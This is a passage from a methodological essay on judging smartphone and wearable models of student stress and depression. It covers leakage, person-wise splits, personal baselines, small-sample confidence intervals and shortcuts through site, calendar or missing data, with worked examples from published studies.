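**Neighbouring records.** Keeping a person's data in both sets creates a further problem when records overlap in time. With Adler and colleagues' three-day windows, for example, the records for day 6 and day 7 share two days. A random split would put many such near-copies on both sides, but their leave-one-subject-out test avoided this. *Take it Personally* (2026), on detecting emotions from pulse readings, warns of the same problem with readings less than a minute apart. A test on later days from the same people needs a gap after training, which for three-day windows means discarding two days. Labels can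 overlap too. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so answers given a week apart partly describe the same days.

Researchers often have far more features than people and keep only those that best separate the classes. If they choose features using everyone's labels and then split the data, the test labels have already influenced the model. Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 gene measurements each. Choosing the measurements before splitting gave an AUROC of 0.998, while choosing them within each training set gave 0.711. Splitting by person wouldn't have prevented this, because each person had only one sample. Choosing the measurements that varied most, without using the labels, did not inflate the AUROC.

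Phone datasets have fewer features, but the risk remains. The College Experience Study has 172 features. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* used 35 of them, which earlier researchers had selected from the same dataset. An evaluator should ask whether such a selection used the labels of students who later appear in the test set.

Researchers usually put features on a common scale by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. They should calculate both from the training data only. Including the test data often makes little difference, since scaling doesn't use the labels. It matters more when researchers compare each student's day with that student's average for the whole term, because that average isn't available to an app on the first day.

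**Oversampling.** Stressed or depressed people are usually a minority, so researchers may balance the classes by copying their records or creating artificial ones that lie between real ones (SMOTE). If they do this before splitting the data, copies of a test record can end up in the training set. In *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, oversampling before splitting raised the AUROC on one small dataset by as much as 0.14 with copying and 0.23 with SMOTE. The difference was tiny on very large datasets. Removing records from the majority class before splitting caused no bias.

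*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* shows that this leak can also favour the wrong algorithm. The study classified social media posts into six mental health categories and measured macro-F1, the average across categories of a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers cut posts into pieces and oversampled them before splitting the data into training and test sets, gradient-boosted trees scored 0.960 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.686. Without the leak, the two methods scored 0.670 and 0.658, which reduced the gap from 0.274 to 0.012.

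**Choosing the best model.** Trying several models and reporting the one with the best test score is also leakage, even if every split is by person. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 40 people in which the features had no relation to the label. Picking the best of eight models and running a permutation test on that model alone gave a false positive in 24% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the selection for each shuffle of the labels reduced this to 4%. Alve then applied this full procedure to 38 StudentLife participants, 7 of whom had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more at the end of term. The AUROC was 0.64, and about 17% of label shuffles gave an AUROC at least as high.

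### The case for mixing a person's data

Some researchers defend record-wise splits. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) describes a debate that began during the peer review of Saeb and colleagues' paper. Max Little, one of the reviewers, argued that people can differ so much that leaving someone out removes the pattern a model needs to learn. The model then underfits, and its low score may be due more to the missing data than to any earlier identity confounding. Little added that splitting by person doesn't remove other confounds. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can still pass the test by detecting age.

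The point about age is right and is one reason to compare the cohort with the target population first. The underfitting argument is less convincing for a model meant for strangers. The model has no data from a new user either, so a low score is a fair prediction of how well it will work for that person. Recruiting more people may raise the score. Underfitting also cannot explain how a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on shuffled labels.

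A mixed split makes sense if users will supply labels before they rely on the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) simulated brain recordings from 30 people and found a gap of 26 percentage points between the two splits. It treats the gap as the difference between classifying a new recording from a known person and classifying one from a new person. A population-level model contains no data from its users, so it has to do the second, harder task. A partly personalised model has some data from each user and may only need to do the first.

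In *A Comparative Study*, personalising the models with a set of learned numbers for each student raised macro-F1 by more than 0.3 in forecasts of PHQ-4 categories at Dartmouth. But a new student has no such numbers until they have supplied data, and part of the gain could come from the models learning each student's usual score.

### What a personalised test must include

The test has to follow the order in which the app would receive the data. Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer in the 2017 debate, recommended holding out future measurements when a model will follow the same patient over time. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* makes the same distinction between testing on later data, for monitoring known people, and testing on new people, for screening. A random split of days lets the model use Tuesday and Thursday to predict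 Wednesday. *Take it Personally* instead split each participant's data chronologically, keeping whole days together.

The amount of training data should also match what the app will collect from each user. Training on 80% of a ten-week term assumes that users will rate their stress for eight weeks before receiving any predictions. If the app will ask for two weeks of ratings, the evaluation should use only two weeks of each new user's ratings for training. *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* advises researchers to decide whether they want personal or general predictions and to register their cross-validation plan before starting the analysis.

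The model must then beat a baseline that predicts each person's own past average, or their most common answer if the label is a category. In the example of the ten students, this baseline is right every day without using any phone data, so the model's 100% accuracy is no evidence that the phone data help.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, call the improvement over this baseline "user lift":

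user lift = error of the person's own baseline − error of the model.

In "Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning," DeMasi, Kording and Recht used location data to predict whether 15 StudentLife participants were stressed on a given day, with a separate model for each student. The models were wrong on 29.09% of days. A personal baseline, which always predicts a student's most common state, was wrong on 29.19%, and the difference of 0.10 percentage points could easily be chance. For happiness in a second dataset, with 31 people from a university community, the models did 2.17 percentage points worse than the baseline. About 77% of the studies in their literature review made no comparison with a personal baseline.

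The positive results are small. *Well-Being Tracking via Smartphone-Measured Activity and Sleep* reports that personal models improved predictions of good and bad days by about 5% for both mood and energy. In Phanord and colleagues' study, models trained on one student at a time averaged an R² between −0.16 and −0.06 across test folds, which is worse than predicting the mean.

DeMasi and colleagues calculated the baseline from the whole study period, but a baseline used to decide on deployment should use only the ratings available before each prediction. They recommend reporting the lift for each person, because a good average can hide users for whom the model does worse than the baseline. An AUROC pooled over all students and days has a similar weakness, because a model can score well by ranking usually stressed students above usually calm ones, even if it never detects a change in any one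 student.

The right test for the hospital that wants to monitor its night staff depends on whether the staff will rate their stress before the model starts scoring them. If occupational health wants scores from the first day, a record-wise result is irrelevant, and even a split by person only shows how well the model does on new students. If each nurse first rates their stress for two weeks, the team can train on those ratings and test on the following weeks. The model then has to predict a nurse's bad weeks better than the nurse's own two-week average does. Otherwise, the hospital could use the ratings without collecting phone data.

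## Working out how much a small cohort can show

Even a test with a proper split can mislead if it includes too few people. The third check estimates how far a reported score could be from the true one. It needs only a calculator and four counts from the paper: participants, positive cases, features used and models tried.

### Counting people instead of records

Papers on phone sensing often report impressive numbers of records. Borelli, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Depressive Symptoms in College Students Using Multimodal Passive Sensing Data*, collected 355 weekly PHQ-9 questionnaires, but from only 28 students. One student's answers resemble each other, so another week from the same student adds less information than a week from a new one. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

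effective n = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of people, m the number of records per person, and ρ the correlation between two records from the same person. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for weekly depression scores. The 355 questionnaires, about 13 per student, are then worth about 44 independent ones. Even if the same 28 students answered every week for the rest of their lives, the figure would never exceed 28 / 0.6, or about 47. The same 355 questionnaires from 56 students would be worth about 84.

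Borelli and colleagues' model used 104 features to classify each week as above or below a low PHQ-9 cut-off. It was right on 75 of 101 test records, which came from the same 28 students. The team also trained separate models for students who had received a mental health exercise on their phones and for those who had not. Accuracy was 71% on 52 records for the first group and 64% on 50 records for the second. Even if every record were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 7-point gap could therefore be due to chance, although Borelli and colleagues suggest that the exercise made students more alike and so easier to predict.

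### Why the spread over repeated splits is too narrow

Müller and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.82 ± 0.03 for their 57 students, based on 100 random splits with 11 or 12 students in each test set. An AUROC from so few people varies by much more than 0.03 from one split to the next, so the ±0.03 must describe the average of the 100 results. With 10,000 splits it would shrink to about ±0.003 without any new students. It reflects the chance involved in splitting these 57 students and leaves out the chance involved in recruiting them. The paper's significance test has the same weakness, because it treats the 100 splits as 100 independent observations.

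*Passive sensing data predicts stress in university students* (Shvetcov, Funke Kupper and colleagues, 2024) makes a related mistake by concluding that 409 students were enough because results differed by only 1.7% across ten cross-validation folds.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) explains that error bars based on the variation between folds are too narrow because the folds share most of their data, so their results are not independent. In simulations with a known true accuracy, these error bars were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the exercise for AUROC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow. For accuracy, Varoquaux suggests instead using rough margins that cover nine results in ten: ±15 percentage points with 30 people, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000.

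### The interval around an AUROC of 0.82

A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the standard error of an AUROC from the number of people in each class:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀).

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positive cases and n₀ is the number of negative cases. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the chance that two random positive cases both rank above the same random negative case. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the chance that one random positive case ranks above two random negative cases.

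If the 57 students divide almost equally, into 28 with depressive symptoms and 29 without, then for an AUROC of 0.82, Q₁ is 0.695, Q₂ is 0.739 and A² is 0.672. The numerator is 0.148 + 27 × 0.0225 + 28 × 0.0665, or about 2.62. Dividing by 28 × 29 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.71 to 0.93, which is nearly four times as wide as the reported ±0.03.

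Now suppose the true AUROC for such students is 0.57, the figure from the same study's large national sample. The standard error is then about 0.08, so 0.82 is about three standard errors above the true value. Fewer than one study in a thousand would get a result that high by chance.

That calculation understates the uncertainty, for two reasons. First, the classes may be unequal. If only 15 of the 57 students had symptoms, the interval would widen to 0.68–0.96. Second, the formula assumes a single fixed model, whereas cross-validation trains a new one for each split, which adds variance. In Varoquaux's comparison, cross-validation on about 100 brain scans had an error of ±10 points, while chance in the test cases alone would give ±7. If the standard error of the AUROC grew in the same proportion, 0.82 would be about 2.3 standard errors above 0.57, and about one study in 90 would reach 0.82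 by chance.

Researchers also usually make more than one attempt. Müller and colleagues combined three algorithms with four sets of features, and 0.82 was the best of the 12 results. With logistic regression, step counts gave 0.58, demographic data 0.60 and all the features together 0.72. If each of the 12 attempts had a one in 90 chance of reaching 0.82, the chance that at least one did so would be at most 13%, and lower in practice because all 12 used the same students. But 12 counts only the reported combinations, not choices such as requiring a minimum number of location records, which removed 37 students.

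Varoquaux measured how much such choices can matter by comparing nearly 50 standard ways of analysing one person's brain scans, using labels altered so that the true accuracy was 50%. Measured accuracy ranged from 44% to 52% with 12 scanning sessions, but the best result reached 71% with only four.

Publication adds another round of selection, since a student study with an AUROC of 0.57 is less likely to appear in a journal than one with 0.82. Müller and colleagues did publish their weak national result, but they were using a method that had looked promising in earlier student studies. Chance combined with many analysis choices and selective publication is therefore a more likely explanation than chance alone. Movement may also be more closely related to depression among students on one campus than among other people. No calculation on 57 students can separate these explanations.

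### How many people a model with 170 features needs

The interval depends on how many people the model was tested on. Training also requires enough people, because the model must estimate a weight for each feature. An old rule of thumb is to have ten positive cases per feature. Müller and colleagues' study used 170 location features, so by this rule it would have needed 1,700 students with depressive symptoms. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a protocol for a study of depression, calls such rules too simplistic.

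Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed choosing the sample size so that the model's weights are not much exaggerated. Their full method has three criteria, and researchers take the largest of the three answers. The model should need little correction for overfitting, its apparent fit should be close to its true fit, and the data should pin down the overall share of positive cases. The first criterion gives

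n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)],

where p is the number of weights to estimate and S is the shrinkage factor. An S of 0.9 means that the weights need shrinking by 10% to suit new people. R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of fit that can't exceed 0.75 when the classes are equal. If no earlier study supplies a value, researchers can assume 15% of the maximum, or 0.1125.

Under these assumptions, *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* gives a minimum of 749 people for ten predictors, or about 75 per predictor. At that rate, a model with 170 predictors needs at least about 12,700 people, and 57 students are too few for a model with even one predictor.

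The cohort is still too small under more optimistic assumptions. If the AUROC really is 0.82 and the scores in each class follow a bell curve, R² is about 0.29. The minimum then falls to about 4,300 people, and 57 students can support two features. The third criterion requires a large sample even for a model with no features. If half of students are depressed, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points requires 385 people, and 57 people give a margin of 13 points.

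Large health datasets can meet these requirements. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, on complications in pregnancy, calculated that a model with 118 weights needed at least 12,196 people, and had data on 13,360 deliveries. A study must meet every criterion, and the strictest one differs between studies. In an example with 19 predictors from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, the three criteria require 378, 488 and 232 people, so the study needs at least 488.

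The figure of 12,700 does not apply literally to phone data. Many of the 170 features overlap, since 132 of them are the averages, minimums, maximums and standard deviations of 33 daily measures. Müller and colleagues also used penalised regression, which keeps the weights small. But they had to choose the strength of the penalty from the data too, and with 57 students that meant testing on groups of about 15. The more flexible tree-based models did worse on the students, apparently because they overfitted. A team with 57 students would do better to choose two or three features in advance, based on earlier research, than to let an algorithm search through 170.

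### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Published accuracy tends to fall as studies grow, even though more data should make a model better. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half the variation in accuracy. Varoquaux found a similar decline across several reviews of brain imaging. One explanation that doesn't involve flawed methods is that small studies recruit more uniform groups, which may really be easier to classify.

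Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, tested whether small samples could produce high accuracy without any such difference. They drew all their samples from one pool of 1,868 people, half of them with depression. Using brain scans from the whole pool, they reached an accuracy of 61%. They drew 1,000 samples of each size and varied the training and test sets separately.

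| What was small | Accuracy with 20 people | Accuracy with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study, with leave-one-subject-out testing | 10% to 95% | 35% to 81% |
| Only the test set | 35% to 95% | 51% to 79% |
| Only the training set, with 300 people for testing | 32% to 69% | 51% to 70% |

The very high accuracies came from small test sets. A small training set sometimes produced a poor model, but never one that looked excellent when tested on 300 cases. The errors went in both directions, so if every study were published, about as many results would be too low as too high. But journals seldom publish a classifier with an accuracy of 35%, so the published results tend to be too high.

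Flint and colleagues also found that training on more than about 30 people brought no further improvement. This seems compatible with the minimum of 12,700, because they measured only accuracy, and on a task where a crude rule did about as well as the data allowed. Riley and colleagues' criteria are stricter because they are meant to produce risk estimates that can be trusted for individuals.

Choosing features or tuning a model before splitting the data causes leakage, which inflates accuracy most in small samples. Vabalas and colleagues found that when models were trained on pure noise, this leakage raised measured accuracy well above the true 50%, and the excess was still visible with 1,000 people. Choosing features early inflated accuracy more than tuning early did. Unlike sampling error, this bias is always upward, so averaging many small studies doesn't remove it.

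### Forty-eight studies of undergraduates

*How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression* (Schaab, Calvetti and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies that predicted depression, anxiety or stress in undergraduates, with samples of 24 to 4,184 people. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% for stress, 54% to 98% for anxiety and 73.5% to 99% for depression. Of the 33 studies that reported accuracy, 30 had at least one result above 70%.

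These ranges combine very different tasks. The 100% for stress came from a laboratory study in which researchers put 34 students under stress and recorded their heart and muscle signals. The 63% came from a study of 48 students in daily life that used mainly phone data. Some of the high results for anxiety and depression came from models whose inputs included questionnaire answers about the same symptoms. One model predicted the level of anxiety from anxiety symptoms with 98% accuracy, which is not evidence of what a phone can detect.

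The review used GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence, and rated the certainty of the evidence from every group of studies "very low", the lowest grade. It cited problems with how the studies measured outcomes, how few used clinicians' assessments, and datasets that did not represent students well. It found that only one study included external validation and only nine dealt with class imbalance, which can inflate plain accuracy.

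Schaab and colleagues still say most of the models perform adequately and consider them promising for public health. The GRADE rating is the better guide, because nearly all the accuracies come from tests within a single cohort.

### Dropping the students in the middle

Researchers can also raise a score by changing who counts as a case. Shvetcov and colleagues studied 409 Australian students who used a mental health app for 30 days. They first tried to predict each student's stress score from movement data, but the strongest feature had a correlation of only 0.17. They then divided the students into three groups, with no, mild to moderate, or severe stress, and the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

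Next they removed the whole mild to moderate group and had the models separate the two extremes. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.79, and five simpler models reached 0.67 to 0.70. They then raised the cut-off for severe stress from 2 to 2.2 standard deviations above the population average, and the neural network reached 0.90. The questionnaire gives only even totals, so on a single questionnaire this last step removes only the students who scored 28.

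The paper's tables contradict its claim that the last step improved every model on every measure. The AUROC fell for three of the six models, in one case from 0.68 to 0.55. The neural network's F1 score is reported as 0.83, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.87. This is impossible because the paper defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which cannot be lower than both. Changes this erratic suggest that few severely stressed students were left for testing.

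Removing students with mid-range stress raises a model's measured performance even when the phone data are no more informative. Suppose stress follows a bell curve and a phone-based score has a correlation of 0.3 with it.

| Students kept | Correlation among those kept | AUROC for more stressed against less stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, divided at the average | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| The most and least stressed third | 0.36 | 0.68 |
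| The most and least stressed tenth | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The link between phone data and stress is the same in every row, but the task gets easier because the students who are hardest to classify are no longer included. In Shvetcov and colleagues' study, the correlation for the number of places visited likewise rose from 0.17 to 0.37 and then to 0.41.

An app can't leave out students with middling stress, because it would first need to know everyone's stress level. Suppose the model in the last row is used on a campus of 1,000 students and flags everyone with an above-average phone score. It flags 71 of the 100 most stressed students and 29 of the 100 least stressed, so in a test on only those two groups, 71% of its flags would be correct. But it also flags 400 of the 800 students in between, so only 14% of all its flags go to the most stressed tenth.

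Shvetcov and colleagues removed the middle group because, they argued, moderate stress can be helpful and affects people differently. They list the failure to detect moderate stress as a limitation. Comparing extremes is a reasonable first test of whether phone data contain any signal. But they chose the final groups only after seeing the models fail on earlier ones, so the 0.90 needs to be confirmed on new students with the cut-off fixed in advance. Anyone judging such a model should ask for its results on all the students, including the middle group.

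### What a small study can claim

Small studies are a good way to find out whether a method is practical. In Borelli and colleagues' study, students missed only 4 weekly questionnaires, while 16% of the phone data and 11% of the wearable data were missing. About a quarter of the enrolled students withdrew. Figures like these help researchers plan a larger study, and they don't depend on whether the model works.

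A small study can also refute a claim of high performance. If a model had scored an AUROC of 0.57 on 57 students split evenly between the two classes, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 0.72, low enough to reject a claim of 0.90 for similar students. A study this small provides much weaker evidence for ranking algorithms, identifying the behaviours that matter most, or comparing subgroups of a dozen people.

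A fair summary of the 57-student result would be: "Among 57 students at one university, the best of 12 combinations of algorithm and features had an AUROC of 0.82, with a 95% interval at least as wide as 0.71 to 0.93." To narrow the interval to about ±0.05, the researchers would have to test the finished model on about 280 similar students.

The hospital can apply the same arithmetic to the model it has been offered. If the developers report an AUROC of 0.75 from 60 students split equally between the two classes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.87. This interval applies only to similar students and does not account for the effects of night shifts.

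## Testing whether the model has learned the site, the calendar or the gaps in the data

A model can do well on a large, properly split test without detecting stress or mood. If the stressed people in a study mostly came from one campus, answered in exam weeks or left their phones switched off, the model can score well by using those facts instead. Splitting by person doesn't expose such a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well for new participants in the same study. It tends to fail when the model is used elsewhere.

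Evaluators look for shortcuts by training simple baseline models on the suspected shortcut alone, using the same training and test participants as for the full model. They also train a model on the shortcut and the sensor data together. The sensor data are worth collecting only if this combined model predicts better than the baseline.

| Baseline | What it knows | What a score close to the full model's means | Next step |
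|---|---|---|---|
| Site only | Which campus, clinic or study the person came from | The model may be recognising groups with different rates of stress or depression | Score the model within each site |
| Demographics only | Age, sex and similar facts | The sensors may be a costly way of estimating someone's age, and age can't show that a person is getting worse | Compare people of similar age and the same sex |
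| Calendar only | Week of term or date | The model may be following deadlines | Compare people who answered in the same week |
| Missing data only | How much data each sensor failed to record | The model may be detecting who charges and wears the device | Test on people with similar amounts of data |

A personalised model must beat each person's own average as well as these baselines. If the inputs include earlier questionnaire scores, those need a baseline too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) developed *MC-TRCM*, a model for incomplete phone and wearable data. They sorted the columns of public datasets into sensor values, missing-data indicators, earlier symptoms, demographics and clinical history to run matched comparisons between these sources.

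If a model only ties with a baseline that uses nothing but the shortcut, its score is no evidence that it has learned anything else. The model may still not be using the shortcut, since two models can reach the same score in different ways.

### Students in the Netherlands and outpatients in Germany

*Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues, 2026) pooled two studies that used the same Garmin wristband. One followed 187 students in the Netherlands and the other 95 outpatients at a clinic in Trier, Germany. Its model used 22 measures of steps, sleep and heart rate over two weeks to predict whether a person's PHQ-9 score was 10 or more. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on people left out of training. A model whose only input was which study each person belonged to reached 0.78.

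The counts in the paper are enough to calculate the site-only score. Of the 95 outpatients, 82 scored 10 or more, compared with 47 of the 187 students. A rule that flags every outpatient and no students catches 82 of the 129 high scorers (a sensitivity of 0.64) and leaves 140 of the 153 low scorers unflagged (a specificity of 0.92). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here about 0.78.

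The paper reports the opposite for this rule, a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.65. Its own counts for the 85 test participants show that it reversed the two classes:

| Model | High scorers caught, of 37 | Low scorers wrongly flagged, of 48 | Correct, of 85 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site only | 24 | 4 | 68 | 0.78 |
| Wristband only | 27 | 8 | 67 | 0.82 |
| Site and wristband | 26 | 5 | 69 | 0.85 |

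The swap doesn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect the paper's conclusions. Hehlmann and colleagues write that their model was better at identifying depression than at identifying its absence, but it missed 27% of the high scorers and wrongly flagged 17% of the low scorers. They also credit the wristband-only model with the best F1 score, 0.82 compared with 0.74 for site alone, but the 0.82 is for the low scorers and the 0.74 is for the high scorers. The wristband model's F1 for the high scorers is 0.75.

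Much of the difference between the groups came from how they were recruited. The student study was designed to find early signs of depression, so it excluded anyone with a PHQ-9 score of 14 or more. The clinic's study included only people with a diagnosed depressive disorder. Average scores were about 7 for the students and 15 for the outpatients.

The groups also differed in ways that a wristband can record. High scorers woke at about 7:15 on average and low scorers at about 8:30. Waking early can be a symptom of depression, but nearly two-thirds of the high scorers were outpatients, few of whom were students, and they may have had to get up earlier. The outpatients were also older, averaging 30 compared with 24, even though the researchers had selected students to match them on age. Adjusting for age reduced the wristband model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.71. That removes about a third of the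 model's advantage over guessing, though the paper calls the decrease slight.

In their preprint, *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*, Hehlmann and colleagues say their main limitation is that the model may partly tell the two groups apart instead of identifying people with depression. They still argue that the wristband adds something, because the model with both site and wristband data reached 0.85, compared with 0.78 for site alone.

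### Scoring within each group

A university counselling service would use such a model only on students, and a clinic only on patients. Everyone in either place would come from the same site, so the site-only rule would have an AUROC of 0.5. The service needs to know how well the model ranks students against other students. Hehlmann and colleagues leave that question to larger and better balanced studies.

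The test set has 37 high scorers and 48 low scorers, which gives 1,776 pairs of one high scorer and one low scorer. In 1,056 of these pairs, the high scorer is an outpatient and the low scorer is a student, so the site-only rule ranks them correctly. In 52, the reverse is true and the rule ranks them wrongly. In the remaining 668, both people come from the same group and the rule does no better than chance. As a rough estimate, if the combined model ranked every outpatient above every student, it would have to rank about 68% of the same-group pairs correctly to reach 0.85 overall.

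An AUROC of 0.68 within groups would be a modest but real signal, which supports the researchers' argument. However, the test set included only 13 high-scoring and 44 low-scoring students, so the 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.50 to 0.86, and the wristband may add nothing for students. The outpatient data can't resolve this either, because only four outpatients in the test set had low scores.

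The paper's permutation test (p = 0.002) doesn't show whether the wristband adds anything to the site. Hehlmann and colleagues shuffled the labels among all the training participants, which also broke the link between site and depression. The test therefore shows that the model beats chance, but the site-only rule does too. A restricted permutation, which shuffles labels only within each group, would test whether the wristband adds anything.

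### Pneumonia and the hospital's X-ray machine

Medical imaging provided a clear example of site recognition years earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

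The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, about as well as within either of its own hospitals. The pooled score is misleading because comparing the Indiana result with it alone would suggest that the network had failed to transfer.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing the marker would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

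The researchers then varied the link between hospital and disease, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on their pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The shortcut may therefore have made the network worse at detecting pneumonia as well as inflating its pooled score, although Indiana had only 39 cases and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

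Differences between sites are sometimes differences in equipment. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that networks for detecting COVID-19 transferred between two institutions if their X-ray devices responded to radiation in the same way, but not if the devices responded differently. Phone studies that mix borrowed and personal phones should therefore add a baseline that predicts from the phone model alone.

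### The week of term

Suppose 100 students rate their stress once a week for ten weeks. In three deadline weeks, half of them are highly stressed, and in the other seven weeks one in ten is. That makes 220 high ratings and 780 others. A rule that flags everyone in deadline weeks and nobody in other weeks uses no information about individual students, yet it catches 150 of the 220 high ratings and correctly leaves 630 of the 780 others unflagged, for an AUROC of 0.74.

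A phone model could match this score by detecting exam season from students spending less time at the gym and more at the library. Comparing students only with others who answered in the same week would reveal this, because the calendar rule gives all of them the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5. If a model scores 0.75 overall but 0.55 within weeks, the counselling service is mostly learning from it that it is exam season.

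For a fair comparison, the calendar baseline should predict each week's average among the training students. If the model will make predictions during the term, the baseline should instead use that week's average from earlier terms. For a personalised model, a stronger baseline adds the week's typical rise or fall to each student's own average.

Season can have the same effect over longer periods. Hehlmann and colleagues collected data from their two groups in partly different years and did not model the time of year. They also warn that the students' wristband data may partly reflect academic stress.

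### What the gaps reveal

People may stop wearing or charging a device because of how they feel. *Population differences in wearable device wear time* found that people with symptoms of depression or anxiety wore their devices less, and that the difference was larger among people with a diagnosis. The review *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* notes that few studies explicitly modelled missing data.

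*Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) followed 178 patients and cites the team's earlier finding that the gaps in these patients' data were not random. RADAR-MDD, which used phones and Fitbits to follow people with depression in several European countries, produced mixed results. One analysis, *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, found that people with more severe depression at the start contributed less data. Another, *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)*, covered 623 participants and found no significant difference in Fitbit wear time between those who had symptoms at the start and those who did not. Evaluators therefore have to measure how missing data relates to symptoms in each dataset.

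Researchers can test how well gaps in the data predict stress or mood on their own by replacing every sensor reading with a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is missing, then training the same kind of model on the result. Deleting a column such as Adler and colleagues' count of missing days doesn't remove information about gaps from the full model, because the other readings can still reflect it. Someone who takes off a watch at noon has a low step count for the day, and if researchers fill gaps with an average, the model can learn to recognise the repeated value. This test is harder with devices that don't record when people are wearing them. The Garmin wristbands in Hehlmann and colleagues' study did not, so a day when someone moved little could look the same as a day when they left the wristband off.

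Missing data can also be a legitimate signal. *Deriving information from missing data* (2020) used missed weekly mood reports, together with completed ones, to distinguish people with bipolar disorder, people with borderline personality disorder and healthy volunteers. If a count of missed days predicts low mood as well as the full model does, an app could use the count instead of collecting location and conversation data. But the count would need testing wherever the reasons for gaps change. For example, gaps that may be a sign of withdrawal among students may occur among nurses just because their phones are in lockers.

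Medical researchers face a similar problem with laboratory tests. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so a model can learn from the pattern of testing as well as from the results. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports how much that pattern contributes to predictions. Papers on phone sensing could report how much the pattern of missing data contributes to theirs.

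### Training a model to tell the cohorts apart

The baselines test shortcuts that someone has already thought of. A site classifier can help to find others. It is a model that predicts which group a person comes from, using the same inputs as the stress model:

1. Combine the features of the original cohort and the target population, leaving out names, ID numbers and anything else that states the group.
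2. Split the data by person.
3. Train the classifier and compute its AUROC on the test participants.
4. Find the features that separate the groups best, and work out why.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the groups, and one near 1 means they hardly overlap. Adler and colleagues turned the classifier's error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. They measured the distance between each held-out person and the training data, which came either from that person's own study alone or from the StudentLife students and the patients with schizophrenia together. When pooling the studies shortened the distance by one point, the prediction error fell by an average of 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 3. The effect is small, but it suggests that the distance is somewhat predictive of how well a model will do.

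A high AUROC doesn't prove that the stress model will fail, however. The groups may differ mainly on features that the stress model barely uses, or its rule may still hold for people unlike those it was trained on. For example, in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) built a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg using data from 1,295 patients, then tested it on three other groups. Their site classifier, which they call a membership model, also used the diagnosis as an input.

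| Group | AUROC of the site classifier | AUROC of the clot model |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients | – | 0.79 |
| First new group, primary care | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Second new group, primary care | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third new group, secondary care | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The clot model ranked patients better in the two groups that differed more from the original patients, because the risks in those groups were more varied. Good results on these groups are stronger evidence that the model will work elsewhere than good results on near-identical patients. Even when the site classifier has a low AUROC, the model's predicted risks can be inaccurate. In the first new group, they were too high, because 16% of the patients had a clot, compared with 22% of the original patients.

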